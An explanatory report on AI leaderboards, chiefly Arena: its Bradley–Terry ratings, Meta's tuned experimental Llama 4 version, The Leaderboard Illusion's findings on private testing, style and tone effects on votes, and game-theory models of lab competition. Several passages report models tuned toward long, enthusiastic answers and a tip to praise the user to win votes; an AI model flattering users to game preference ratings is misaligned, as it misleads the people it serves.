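Companies also began to advertise scores on tests that only they can run. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, promoted a model with results from its own CursorBench. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the companies can check these scores. Rivals also can't practise for a private test, so labs will have fewer common targets in coding if private tests replace public ones.

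## Arena, the leaderboard decided by users' votes

Arena is a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The academic group LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Arena has no answer key, so it covers things that tests like AIME leave out, such as everyday advice and conversation. A lab can raise its model's rating by making the model more capable or by giving its answers a style that voters like.

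### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks an answer or declares a tie, and only then learns the models' names. By November 22, 2026, the main text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes and 427 models, according to Arena (2026).

Arena ranks models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports teams, because a simple win percentage would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. The method gives each model a strength score, choosing the scores that best fit all the votes. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it ranks A above C even if A and C have never met.

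Arena reports these strengths on a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the March 2026 ratings of each company's best model. Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Under the formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model in about 53% of comparisons, leaving ties aside (1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53). In the previous year's report, the first and fourth models were about 97 points apart, which gives the first a win rate of about 64% against the fourth.

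The margin of error for the leading models was about 6 points either way, according to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the March data. Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI could therefore easily have been chance, but its 22-point lead over OpenAI probably wasn't.

By November the order had changed.

| Company | Best model, March 2026 | Best model, November 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,494 | 1,527 |
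| Meta | 1,335 | 1,512 |
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1,507 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 1,493 or lower |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 1,493 or lower |

The last two figures are upper limits, because neither company had a model in the top 15 and the fifteenth-ranked model scored 1,493. So the four March leaders were at least 34 points apart, compared with 22 before. Ratings from different dates aren't always comparable, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 both times, so the scale probably hadn't shifted much.

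### Llama 4

Meta's rating had been misleadingly high once before. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, and advertised an Arena rating of 1,417. The announcement, quoted in a comment in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, credited this rating to an "experimental chat version". Meta hadn't released that version, which ranked second on Arena.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed worse outside Arena. Arena's organisers then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that this version placed behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

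The organisers also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions.

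The episode is unusually direct evidence of a lab tuning a model to the preferences of a leaderboard's users. But people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model, so Arena influenced the model Meta submitted more than the one it released.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The team combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

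Some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models under false names and published only the result they preferred. Among versions tested between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 to Meta, all from the month before Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic labs. The Decoder reports 7 from Amazon.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result inflates the rating even if the versions are equally good. If chance makes their measured ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will on average be about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. An error of 20 points is nearly as large as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026.

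Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their figures for its size disagree. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and the main text about 50 points from 20. They also tried it on Arena itself:

- They submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.
- They submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

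Private testing could also explain some of the rapid changes at the top. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took over the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have led twice in a week without testing several versions at once. The close race may therefore partly reflect how many versions each lab had ready, and not only research advancing at the same pace.

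### Who gets the votes and questions

Developers that run their own models for Arena receive the questions that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers get more data if they test more versions or if their models appear more often. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, whereas no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%.

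Old questions are useful preparation because visitors repeat themselves. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

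| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, slipped slightly. By the Elo formula, that rise would add about 200 rating points, so even a tenth of it would matter among the top-ranked models. But MMLU is a narrow check, because the copies trained on Arena data could have become better at open-ended questions, including ones from other sources, without gaining factual knowledge.

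### Arena's reply and later rules

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and so can't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings. That supports their choice of test, but the correlation might weaken for models trained specifically on Arena data.

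One dispute, over the share of open models, was mostly about what counts as "open." Arena put the share at 40.9% and objected that the paper reported only 8.8%. The paper's figure was 8.9%, and it covered only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena argued that the simulated gains from private testing depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It calculated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error.

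New votes correct for luck but don't remove real differences between versions. Arena sees this as an advantage, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the best model here is the one Arena's voters prefer, so a lab that tests 27 versions also learns a good deal about those voters' taste.

LMArena has since changed its rules. In May 2025 it said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing without notice, compared with 47 officially listed. From September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, every model that had been tested anonymously before release carried a "preliminary" tag until it had enough new votes.

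Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a rating published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Labs may still test several versions privately and see the results. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

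### What voters reward

Length has the clearest effect on votes. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A beats B = A's strength − B's strength + effect of style differences

The calculation estimates all these effects together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, it attributes that part of their advantage to length and lowers the estimated strength of models that write long answers. It measures length differences relative to the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

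With style control, which corrects for length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The AI Index's March 2026 ratings include this correction, so differences in length and formatting should have less influence on that near-tie.

Tone also affects how users vote. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to classify answers from "very negative" to "very positive", which meant enthusiastic and highly encouraging. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Length had more than five times the effect of any other feature, including tone. Emojis had a very slight negative effect after controlling for the other features, so Llama 4's emojis probably didn't win it many votes by themselves.

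The evidence that Arena voters favor flattery is weaker than the evidence that they favor an encouraging tone, which need not involve flattery. The comment in Mowshowitz's newsletter, which draws on Llama 4's successful answers, lists praising the user as the first step to winning on Arena. That fits the findings on tone, but none of these studies measured praise separately.

Style control also has limits. A long answer may win because it explains the reasoning properly, so correcting for length can remove some real quality along with the padding. Style control can also miss some effects of style. The experimental Llama 4 fell only from second to fifth under it, still far above the released version's 32nd place. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version dropped when they also controlled for tone and emojis, as did xAI's Grok 3, while Claude 3.7 rose.

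A lab could pick up these preferences without aiming at Arena. *From Lists to Emojis* found that models trained to predict human preferences can also favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a significant bias.

### The same taste or the same ability

If labs mainly learned from Arena what voters like, their models' ratings could converge even while the models' abilities differed widely. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how much users gained from better models between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, 61% of the gain came from what Caoui calls model intelligence, measured mainly by benchmark scores, reasoning and how much text a model can handle. The rest came from qualities such as tone, readability and formatting. Intelligence accounted for 71% of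 the gain in coding, but a little over half in practical advice.

These estimates use benchmark scores to measure intelligence, so the benchmarks' faults affect them too. They still make it unlikely that style alone explains the rise in Arena ratings.

The labs did not all adopt the same style. Caoui found that answers from OpenAI's models became easier to read over time, while those from Anthropic's became more complex. Answers from OpenAI and Google also became more assertive, but Anthropic's changed little. Voters strongly disliked tentative answers, so OpenAI and Google moved in the direction that votes reward, though Arena may not have been the reason.

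Models can also become more capable with almost no effect on their ratings. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both had 1,502 points, one fewer than the much older Opus 4.6. But by Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 scored 22 points higher than Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Most visitors probably either don't ask questions hard enough to reveal that difference or can't tell which answer to a very hard question is right.

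The same limitation affects comparisons between companies. GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Terminal-Bench-Science. But in November Carbon ranked first on Arena, while Astra, which had been listed there since September, ranked outside the top 15.

In June 2026 Arena opened a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, which also ranks models by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. Long, cheerful answers should improve a model's ranking less there, but scores based on users' actions can also reward the wrong thing. One score originally measured how well models fixed mistakes after a user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September Arena changed it to give credit for getting things right the first time.

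## A game-theory model of leaderboard competition and its test on Arena data

Arena rates models separately on coding, creative writing and other kinds of question, so its records can show whether rival labs are developing the same strengths. Raman and colleagues modeled mathematically how labs would behave if they competed for users' votes, then looked for similar patterns in two and a half years of Arena ratings. In their model, a shared leaderboard can lead to nearly identical capability profiles or very different ones, depending largely on which skills each lab can improve easily. In the data, performance levels moved much closer together, but some developers kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses throughout.

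### The game

Each lab divides its investment among several skills, such as mathematics and coding. Users then compare its AI model with every rival's, one skill at a time, and the stronger model is more likely to win. The lab wants to win as many comparisons as it can without spending too much:

payoff of lab i = average over rivals j of [ Σₖ wₖ × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ] − c(total investment)

Here θᵢₖ is lab i's capability in skill k, and wₖ is the weight of that skill in the overall result (the weights add up to 1). The function σ turns a difference in capability into a probability of winning. The examples below use the logistic curve, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which also underlies Arena's ratings. The last term, c, is the cost of everything the lab invests.

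A lab's production function describes how much capability it gets for a given investment, and this can differ between labs. For example, a company whose coding tool has thousands of users may learn more about coding per dollar than a rival without one.

Labs' investments are in equilibrium when no lab would gain by changing only its own. Raman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish quickly enough.

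To compare two capability profiles, they treat each lab's capabilities as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

similarity = Σₖ (θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ) / (length of θ₁ × length of θ₂)

A lab with capabilities of 2 and 4 in two skills has a similarity of 1 with a lab at 1 and 2, because the proportions match. Two labs with no skill in common have a similarity of 0. The measure does not depend on performance level, so it can detect a capability monoculture even when one lab is far ahead.

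### Two labs that specialise

Suppose there are two labs and two skills, and each skill counts for half. A lab that invests x₁ in the first skill and x₂ in the second gets capabilities of a·ln(1 + x₁) and b·ln(1 + x₂). Lab 1 has a = 1 and b = 1/4, so it is four times as productive in the first skill as in the second. Lab 2 has the reverse. An investment of s units costs s/18.

In equilibrium each lab invests 1 unit in its own strong skill and nothing in the other. To check this for Lab 1, compare what a little more investment would earn with what it would cost:

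- **Cost.** Each further unit costs 1/18.
- **Strong skill.** Lab 1 leads by log 2, so it wins 2/3 of comparisons. The slope of the logistic curve at that point is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Capability rises at a rate of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 per unit, and the skill has a weight of 1/2. The gain is 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18, exactly the cost.
- **Weak skill.** Lab 1 trails by log 2, where the slope is also 2/9. Capability rises at a rate of only 1/4 per unit. The gain is 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, half the cost.

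Lab 1 therefore has no reason to make a small change to its spending on either skill, and because returns diminish, a larger change wouldn't help either. By symmetry, the same is true of Lab 2.

Raman and colleagues' equations also cover the case in which both labs are equally productive in both skills, which the paper does not work out. The calculation here is new. If all four coefficients are 1, the labs are level in both skills, each wins half the comparisons, and the slope of the curve is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A further unit invested in either skill earns 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/(1 + x). This equals the cost of 1/18 when 1 + x = 2.25, so each lab invests 1.25 in each skill.

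| | Each lab has its own strong skill | Labs equally productive |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1's investment in skills 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Lab 2's investment in skills 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Lab 1's capabilities | 0.69 and 0 | 0.81 and 0.81 |
| Lab 2's capabilities | 0 and 0.69 | 0.81 and 0.81 |
| Overall win rate of each lab | 50% | 50% |
| Cost to each lab | 0.056 | 0.139 |
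| Similarity of profiles | 0 | 1 |

Both columns use the same scoring rule, but the labs specialise completely in the first and form a complete monoculture in the second. The identical labs also spend two and a half times as much, and each still wins only half the time. Users benefit because a closer race gives each lab more reason to invest. Someone who picks the better model for each task gets a capability of 0.81 instead of 0.69.

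Economists call the cause of the difference comparative advantage. A lab has a comparative advantage in a skill if its productivity there, relative to its productivity elsewhere, is higher than its rival's. For labs that invest s₁ and s₂ in their strong skills, Raman and colleagues show that complete specialisation requires:

(a₁ × b₂) / (a₂ × b₁) ≥ (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)

In the example, the left side is 16 and the right side is 4, so the condition holds by a wide margin. The weak coefficient could rise to 1/2 before either lab invested in its weak skill. The left side contains only ratios, so a lab that is worse than its rival at every skill can still have a comparative advantage in one of them.

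### Very different labs with the same profile

Raman and colleagues construct a case in which two labs work in different ways but have matching profiles, so outsiders might wrongly assume that they work alike. Each lab can make two kinds of investment, and each kind helps with both skills, but by different amounts.

| | Effect on skill 1 | Effect on skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1, first kind of investment | 0.50 | 0.10 |
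| Lab 1, second kind of investment | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Lab 2, first kind of investment | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Lab 2, second kind of investment | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Skill 2 makes up 65% of the overall result, so both labs concentrate on it. Lab 1 uses only the second kind of investment, and Lab 2 uses only the first. Their capabilities are about (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292), and the similarity of their profiles is 0.99999.

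For example, one lab might invest in reinforcement learning and another in better pre-training data. They would improve their models in entirely different ways, yet users would hardly be able to tell the results apart. A capability monoculture is therefore not evidence that the labs' methods have converged.

The similarity depends a good deal on the weights. With both skills weighted at 50%, the same calculation gives about 0.89 (again, not a figure from the paper). Lab 2 would then split its money evenly between the two kinds of investment and become much stronger in skill 1 relative to skill 2. An evaluator who gives one skill most of the weight can push very different labs towards that skill.

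### When trailing labs catch up

To study crowding, Raman and colleagues let the labs invest round after round, with each lab considering only its immediate payoff. They prove that every lab's gap to the leader shrinks towards zero in every skill if two conditions hold:

- The return on further investment eventually falls towards zero for every lab.
- Labs direct their improvements towards their gaps, and together close at least a fixed fraction of them in each round.

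Each lab can invest only a limited amount per round, so as returns shrink toward zero, improvements per round do too. If labs always close at least 10% of a gap each round and now improve by only 1 point per round, the gap can't be more than 10 points. As improvements shrink further, the gap must shrink too.

The second condition assumes much of the conclusion, so they also ask when labs would choose to behave this way. Their answer requires trailing labs to have plenty of room for improvement: the further behind a lab is, the more it must gain from another unit of investment. A lab then closes at least this fraction of its gap in each round:

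pμ / (M + pμ)

Here p is the smallest reward that competition gives for an improvement, μ measures how much room for improvement a lab has at a given gap size, and M is the maximum rate at which the cost of a further unit rises. For example, if pμ = 0.05 and M = 0.15, a trailing lab closes at least a quarter of its gap each time.

These conditions are demanding. Every kind of investment must help with every skill, which rules out the specialised labs in the first example, where spending on one skill did nothing for the other. If every gap in every skill disappears, the labs also end up with the same capability profile, not just the same performance level. The theorem therefore can't explain crowding without monoculture, in which labs perform at similar levels but keep different strengths.

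### Strengths and weaknesses on Arena

Raman and colleagues collected Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used the eight categories with ratings available since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations and English. For each date, they used each developer's highest-rated model.

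Raman and colleagues could not apply the cosine measure directly to the ratings, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Comparing raw scores can also make models with different strengths look similar. For example, a model that scores 80, 90 and 50 on three skills and one that scores 80, 50 and 90 have a similarity of 0.91, although each is strong on a skill where the other is weak. They therefore removed each developer's overall strength and each category's general difficulty, and compared what was left. In the example, this leaves (0, 20, −20) and (0, −20, 20), which have a similarity of −1.

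The average similarity across all pairs of developers was −0.048, practically the same as the −0.051 obtained by shuffling developers at random within each category. The paper describes this as little evidence of a profile common to all developers.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because if every developer had the same profile, the calculation would treat that profile as category difficulty and remove it. Only noise would be left, and it would look much like the shuffled data. Checking whether the differences last is a better test.

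In 29 of 104 developer–category pairs, the developer was stronger than its overall rating would suggest in every quarter, or weaker in every quarter. Anthropic was persistently weaker in English, for example, and Cohere was persistently stronger in creative writing. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, one would expect no such pairs. Quarters aren't fully independent, because a company's best model can stay the same for several quarters, but 29 is still far too many to be chance.

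Raman and colleagues also found groups of developers with similar profiles.

| Developers | Relatively strong | Relatively weak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Instruction following, longer queries | English |
| Google and Meta | Creative writing, multi-turn conversations | Coding, mathematics |
| IBM and Microsoft | Mathematics | Creative writing, multi-turn conversations |
| NVIDIA and Amazon | English, coding | Creative writing |

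OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same group, although they compete for the same business customers. Google is in another group, so a customer would find more variety by comparing all three than by comparing only OpenAI and Anthropic.

The average size of developers' relative strengths and weaknesses first grew and later declined, both among the 14 developers present in every quarter and in the full set. The differences have lasted, but developers have recently moved somewhat towards a common profile.

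### Do developers fix their weaknesses?

Raman and colleagues next examined what happens when a company replaces its best model. They measured 106 such replacements by 12 developers in all eight categories, and compared the improvement in each category with the old model's gap to the best rival. A gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.1 points. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and the relationship was strongest among weaker models.

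The calculation allows for each developer's usual position in each category, so its finding that unusual weaknesses fade is consistent with the lasting differences above. If a company normally trails by 20 points in creative writing and slips to 30, its next model tends to recover about half of the additional 10 points. The company may still trail by around 20 points for years.

Part of such a pattern could arise by chance. Suppose a model's true mathematics rating is 1,400 but an unlucky run of votes puts it at 1,390. It appears 10 points further behind its rivals than it really is, and its successor appears to improve by 10 points more. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Raman and colleagues checked for it in two ways:

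- They used the margins of error that Arena publishes to subtract the expected effect. The estimate hardly moved, from 0.487 to 0.480.
- They split 116,257 individual votes randomly in half and calculated two ratings for each model. Nothing about the models differed between the halves, so any "catching up" from one to the other had to be noise. Over 20 random splits the false effect averaged 0.099, about a fifth of the real estimate.

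The second check used only votes from April to July 2025 in three of the eight categories. Even so, the two checks make it unlikely that noisy voting explains most of the result.

Two other explanations remain. Training can turn out unexpectedly badly in one skill, and the next attempt will usually go better whether or not the company works on that skill. This improvement is real, so the checks on voting noise can't remove it. Also, with only about nine replacements per developer, this type of calculation tends to make unusual results look more temporary than they are, which economists call Nickell bias. The true figure could be somewhat lower than 4.8 points.

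An analysis in the paper's appendix matters more for benchmark steering because it comes closest in the study to directly testing whether labs react to each other's scores. If they do, a stronger rival in some category should be followed by a stronger next model in that category. Raman and colleagues therefore separated the gap into the old model's own rating and the best rival's rating. The rival's rating had no detectable effect (estimate −0.078, standard error 0.116). Developers improved where their own models were weak, regardless of how strong the competition was. However, some replacements may have come too soon to reflect a response to rivals' scores.

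### A more crowded top

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, its margin over the 20th by 61%, and its margin over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4.

Some of this crowding comes from the growth of the leaderboard. The 10th-best of 400 runners will normally finish closer to the winner than the 10th-best of 100, even if the runners are no more evenly matched. New developers also raise the count within 100 points, and Arena's votes may not reflect differences on very hard questions. Still, the margins have fallen so much that real crowding probably accounts for much of the fall, though perhaps not all.

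Customers have spread out as well. Raman and colleagues matched the ratings with usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic. (That is a wide band: the leader would win about 70% of votes against a model at its lower edge.) To measure how widely customers spread their use, they calculated an "effective number" of developers:

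effective number = 1 / (sum of squared market shares)

The effective number of developers is 4 when four developers each have a 25% share, but only 1.9 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. On OpenRouter, this number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

They see this as an encouraging sign that competition can offer users many good models with different strengths. The spread of use across more models is consistent with that view, but customers also spread out when products are interchangeable and they choose by price. OpenRouter carries only a small part of all AI use, and software picks the model for some of its traffic.

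### Why the data can't settle the cause

Raman and colleagues say their results don't show that evaluation causes these patterns. All eight categories come from Arena, so the study can't compare them with skills measured elsewhere. It also has no comparison group of developers that ignored Arena. Better chips, shared methods and demand from the same customers could all have narrowed the margins without any leaderboard. The categories also overlap, which makes profiles look more alike than they would on separate tests. A difficult programming question in English, for example, can count towards three categories.

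Raman and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that labs maximise their win rate. They don't claim that labs literally chase one leaderboard. The assumption leaves out price, speed and the costs of running a model, all of which affect what customers choose. It also treats each further percentage point of wins as equally valuable, whereas real companies may care far more about being first.

That difference can change the outcome completely. The paper's appendix covers the case where the win probability is steeper, so that a small lead wins nearly every comparison. Beyond a certain steepness, no equilibrium exists, because a lab that is behind always prefers to overtake the leader.

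### How the rules of a benchmark change labs' choices

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses competition between labs that care only about rank. Each lab has a model of fixed underlying quality and can raise its score by practising for the test. The competition has no stable outcome if overtaking the next model takes less effort than the higher place is worth. In a stable outcome, the lab in last place would not practise, because practice that doesn't raise its rank is wasted. The lab above it could then stop too, and so on up the table. But once no lab is practising, at least one would gain by starting.

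They expect this wherever a benchmark barely separates the models, either because it is saturated or because every model still does badly. The near-tie at 80% on SWE-bench Verified fits that description, and it strongly tempted labs to train for the test.

The proposed remedy is for the benchmark's organisers to give every model the same practice before testing it. In an experiment with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a test of pronouns, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common practice, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change it. That last figure is only a rough estimate, because it comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the measured range. Organisers would also need permission to train closed models, which frontier labs may be reluctant to give.

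Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, use win rate, as Raman and colleagues do, but find that it pushes strong developers towards sameness. In one of their examples, the existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer has a fixed amount of quality to divide between them:

- With 8 points, an even split wins 27% of the time. Putting everything into one task wins 48% on average, so the newcomer specialises.
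- With 12 points, an even split wins 73% and specialising only 50%, so it spreads its effort.

A weak newcomer does best by specialising and a strong one by being good at everything. Donahue and Raghavan also show that two rivals who want more wins will always choose to improve on the same task, because whatever one gains the other loses. The labs in Raman and colleagues' example specialise in different tasks only because they have different production functions. Donahue and Raghavan assume that both rivals have the same ability to improve at every task, which is probably the main reason the two papers reach different conclusions.

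They propose multiplying the quality of a model's answer by the model's chance of being chosen. A lab then earns more from an excellent answer to one kind of question than from adequate answers to many, so it has a reason to specialise. Users would have to rate quality as well as pick a winner, but leaderboards adopted simple votes partly because people are poor at rating quality.

Separate rankings could have a similar effect. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* notes that a developer may enter a model with no chance of leading overall if it could win a narrower ranking, such as one for small or cheap models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) studies how to rank models when users have different preferences. Such a ranking might reward a lab for serving one group especially well.

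A benchmark's choice of questions may influence methods too. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, calculate how much each question should count when labs respond to the weights. In the simplest case:

best weight = social value × ease of improvement / (ease of improvement + risk)

The risk term is larger when results vary more from one training run to the next and when labs dislike uncertainty. If the risk term equals the ease of improvement, the question should count for half its social value.

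Haupt and colleagues then examined older multiple-choice tests, using small models with 4 billion parameters. For half of the questions, the most efficient way to improve was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Reinforcement learning was most efficient for a third, and pre-training for only 14%. They say that giving every question equal weight would therefore favour fine-tuning over pre-training. A lab that tried to raise such a score would be choosing a training method as well as a set of skills, although the proportions could be quite different for frontier models and agentic tests.

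## Whether general ability or chosen emphasis makes scores rise together

Rival labs' scores could rise together even if no lab worked towards any particular test. If one general ability raises a model's scores in mathematics, coding and science, labs that gain it at a similar pace will improve together on every benchmark, including obscure ones. In that case, public tests would measure the labs' progress but not direct it.

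Scores might instead rise together because labs choose which skills to emphasise, whether for benchmarks or for customers, and work on each separately. Correlations between test scores are the usual evidence for general ability, but labs that work hard on many skills at once would produce them too. Experiments that give every model the same practice better distinguish the two explanations, but researchers have run them only on fairly small open models.

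### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks two at a time to see whether they put models in the same order. Its measure, rank correlation, is 1 if two tests rank every model identically, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

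Suppose the best of five models at coding comes third in mathematics, the second and third each move up one place, and the other two stay put. The squared differences in rank are 4, 1 and 1, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Epoch AI's median was 0.73, so benchmarks typically agree about as well as in this example. It also sorted the tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two tests from the same category and 0.68 for two from different ones. A model's place in one subject therefore predicts its place in another nearly as well as it predicts its place on a second test of the same subject. (Epoch AI's notes on its method mention 15 benchmarks and attach 0.68 and 0.79 to the opposite groups, apparently by mistake.)

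This looks like strong support for general ability, though some pairs of tests may have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The median across many pairs is much more reliable than the correlation for any single pair.

Release dates are a bigger problem, as Epoch AI warns. One of its tests has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In the invented example below, three labs each release one model a year.

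| Year of release | Ranks in coding | Ranks of the same models in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2024 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2023 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each year, the model that is best at coding is worst at maths, and the correlation between the two scores is −1. Across all nine models the correlation is 0.8, higher than Epoch AI's median. So scores can be highly correlated even when rivals specialise in opposite skills. A high correlation also doesn't explain why rivals' scores rise at the same time, because scores on different tests would still be correlated if one lab were two years ahead of another in everything.

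The choice of tests can also make scores rise together. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) cites a blog post in which Alibaba's Qwen team reported eight coding-related results, five of them on bug-fixing tasks similar to SWE-bench. Scores on those five would probably rise together even if the model had improved only at that kind of task.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

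If general ability explained everything, removing it from the scores would leave only noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay written after the release of Gemini 3, examines what remains.

The method is principal component analysis. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 in coding and 30, 60 and 90 in mathematics. One number for each model, such as its average, captures all the differences between them. A fourth model with 70 in coding and 40 in mathematics has the same average as the middle one, so telling them apart takes a second number, such as the coding score minus the mathematics score. Principal component analysis calculates such numbers. The first is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as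 possible of the rest.

The main dimension captured about half the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index of 39 benchmarks. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath. The author calls this dimension general capability because a model that scores high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks.

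The second dimension contrasts agentic tasks with vision and advanced mathematics.

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer through its screen | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer through its screen | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
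| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

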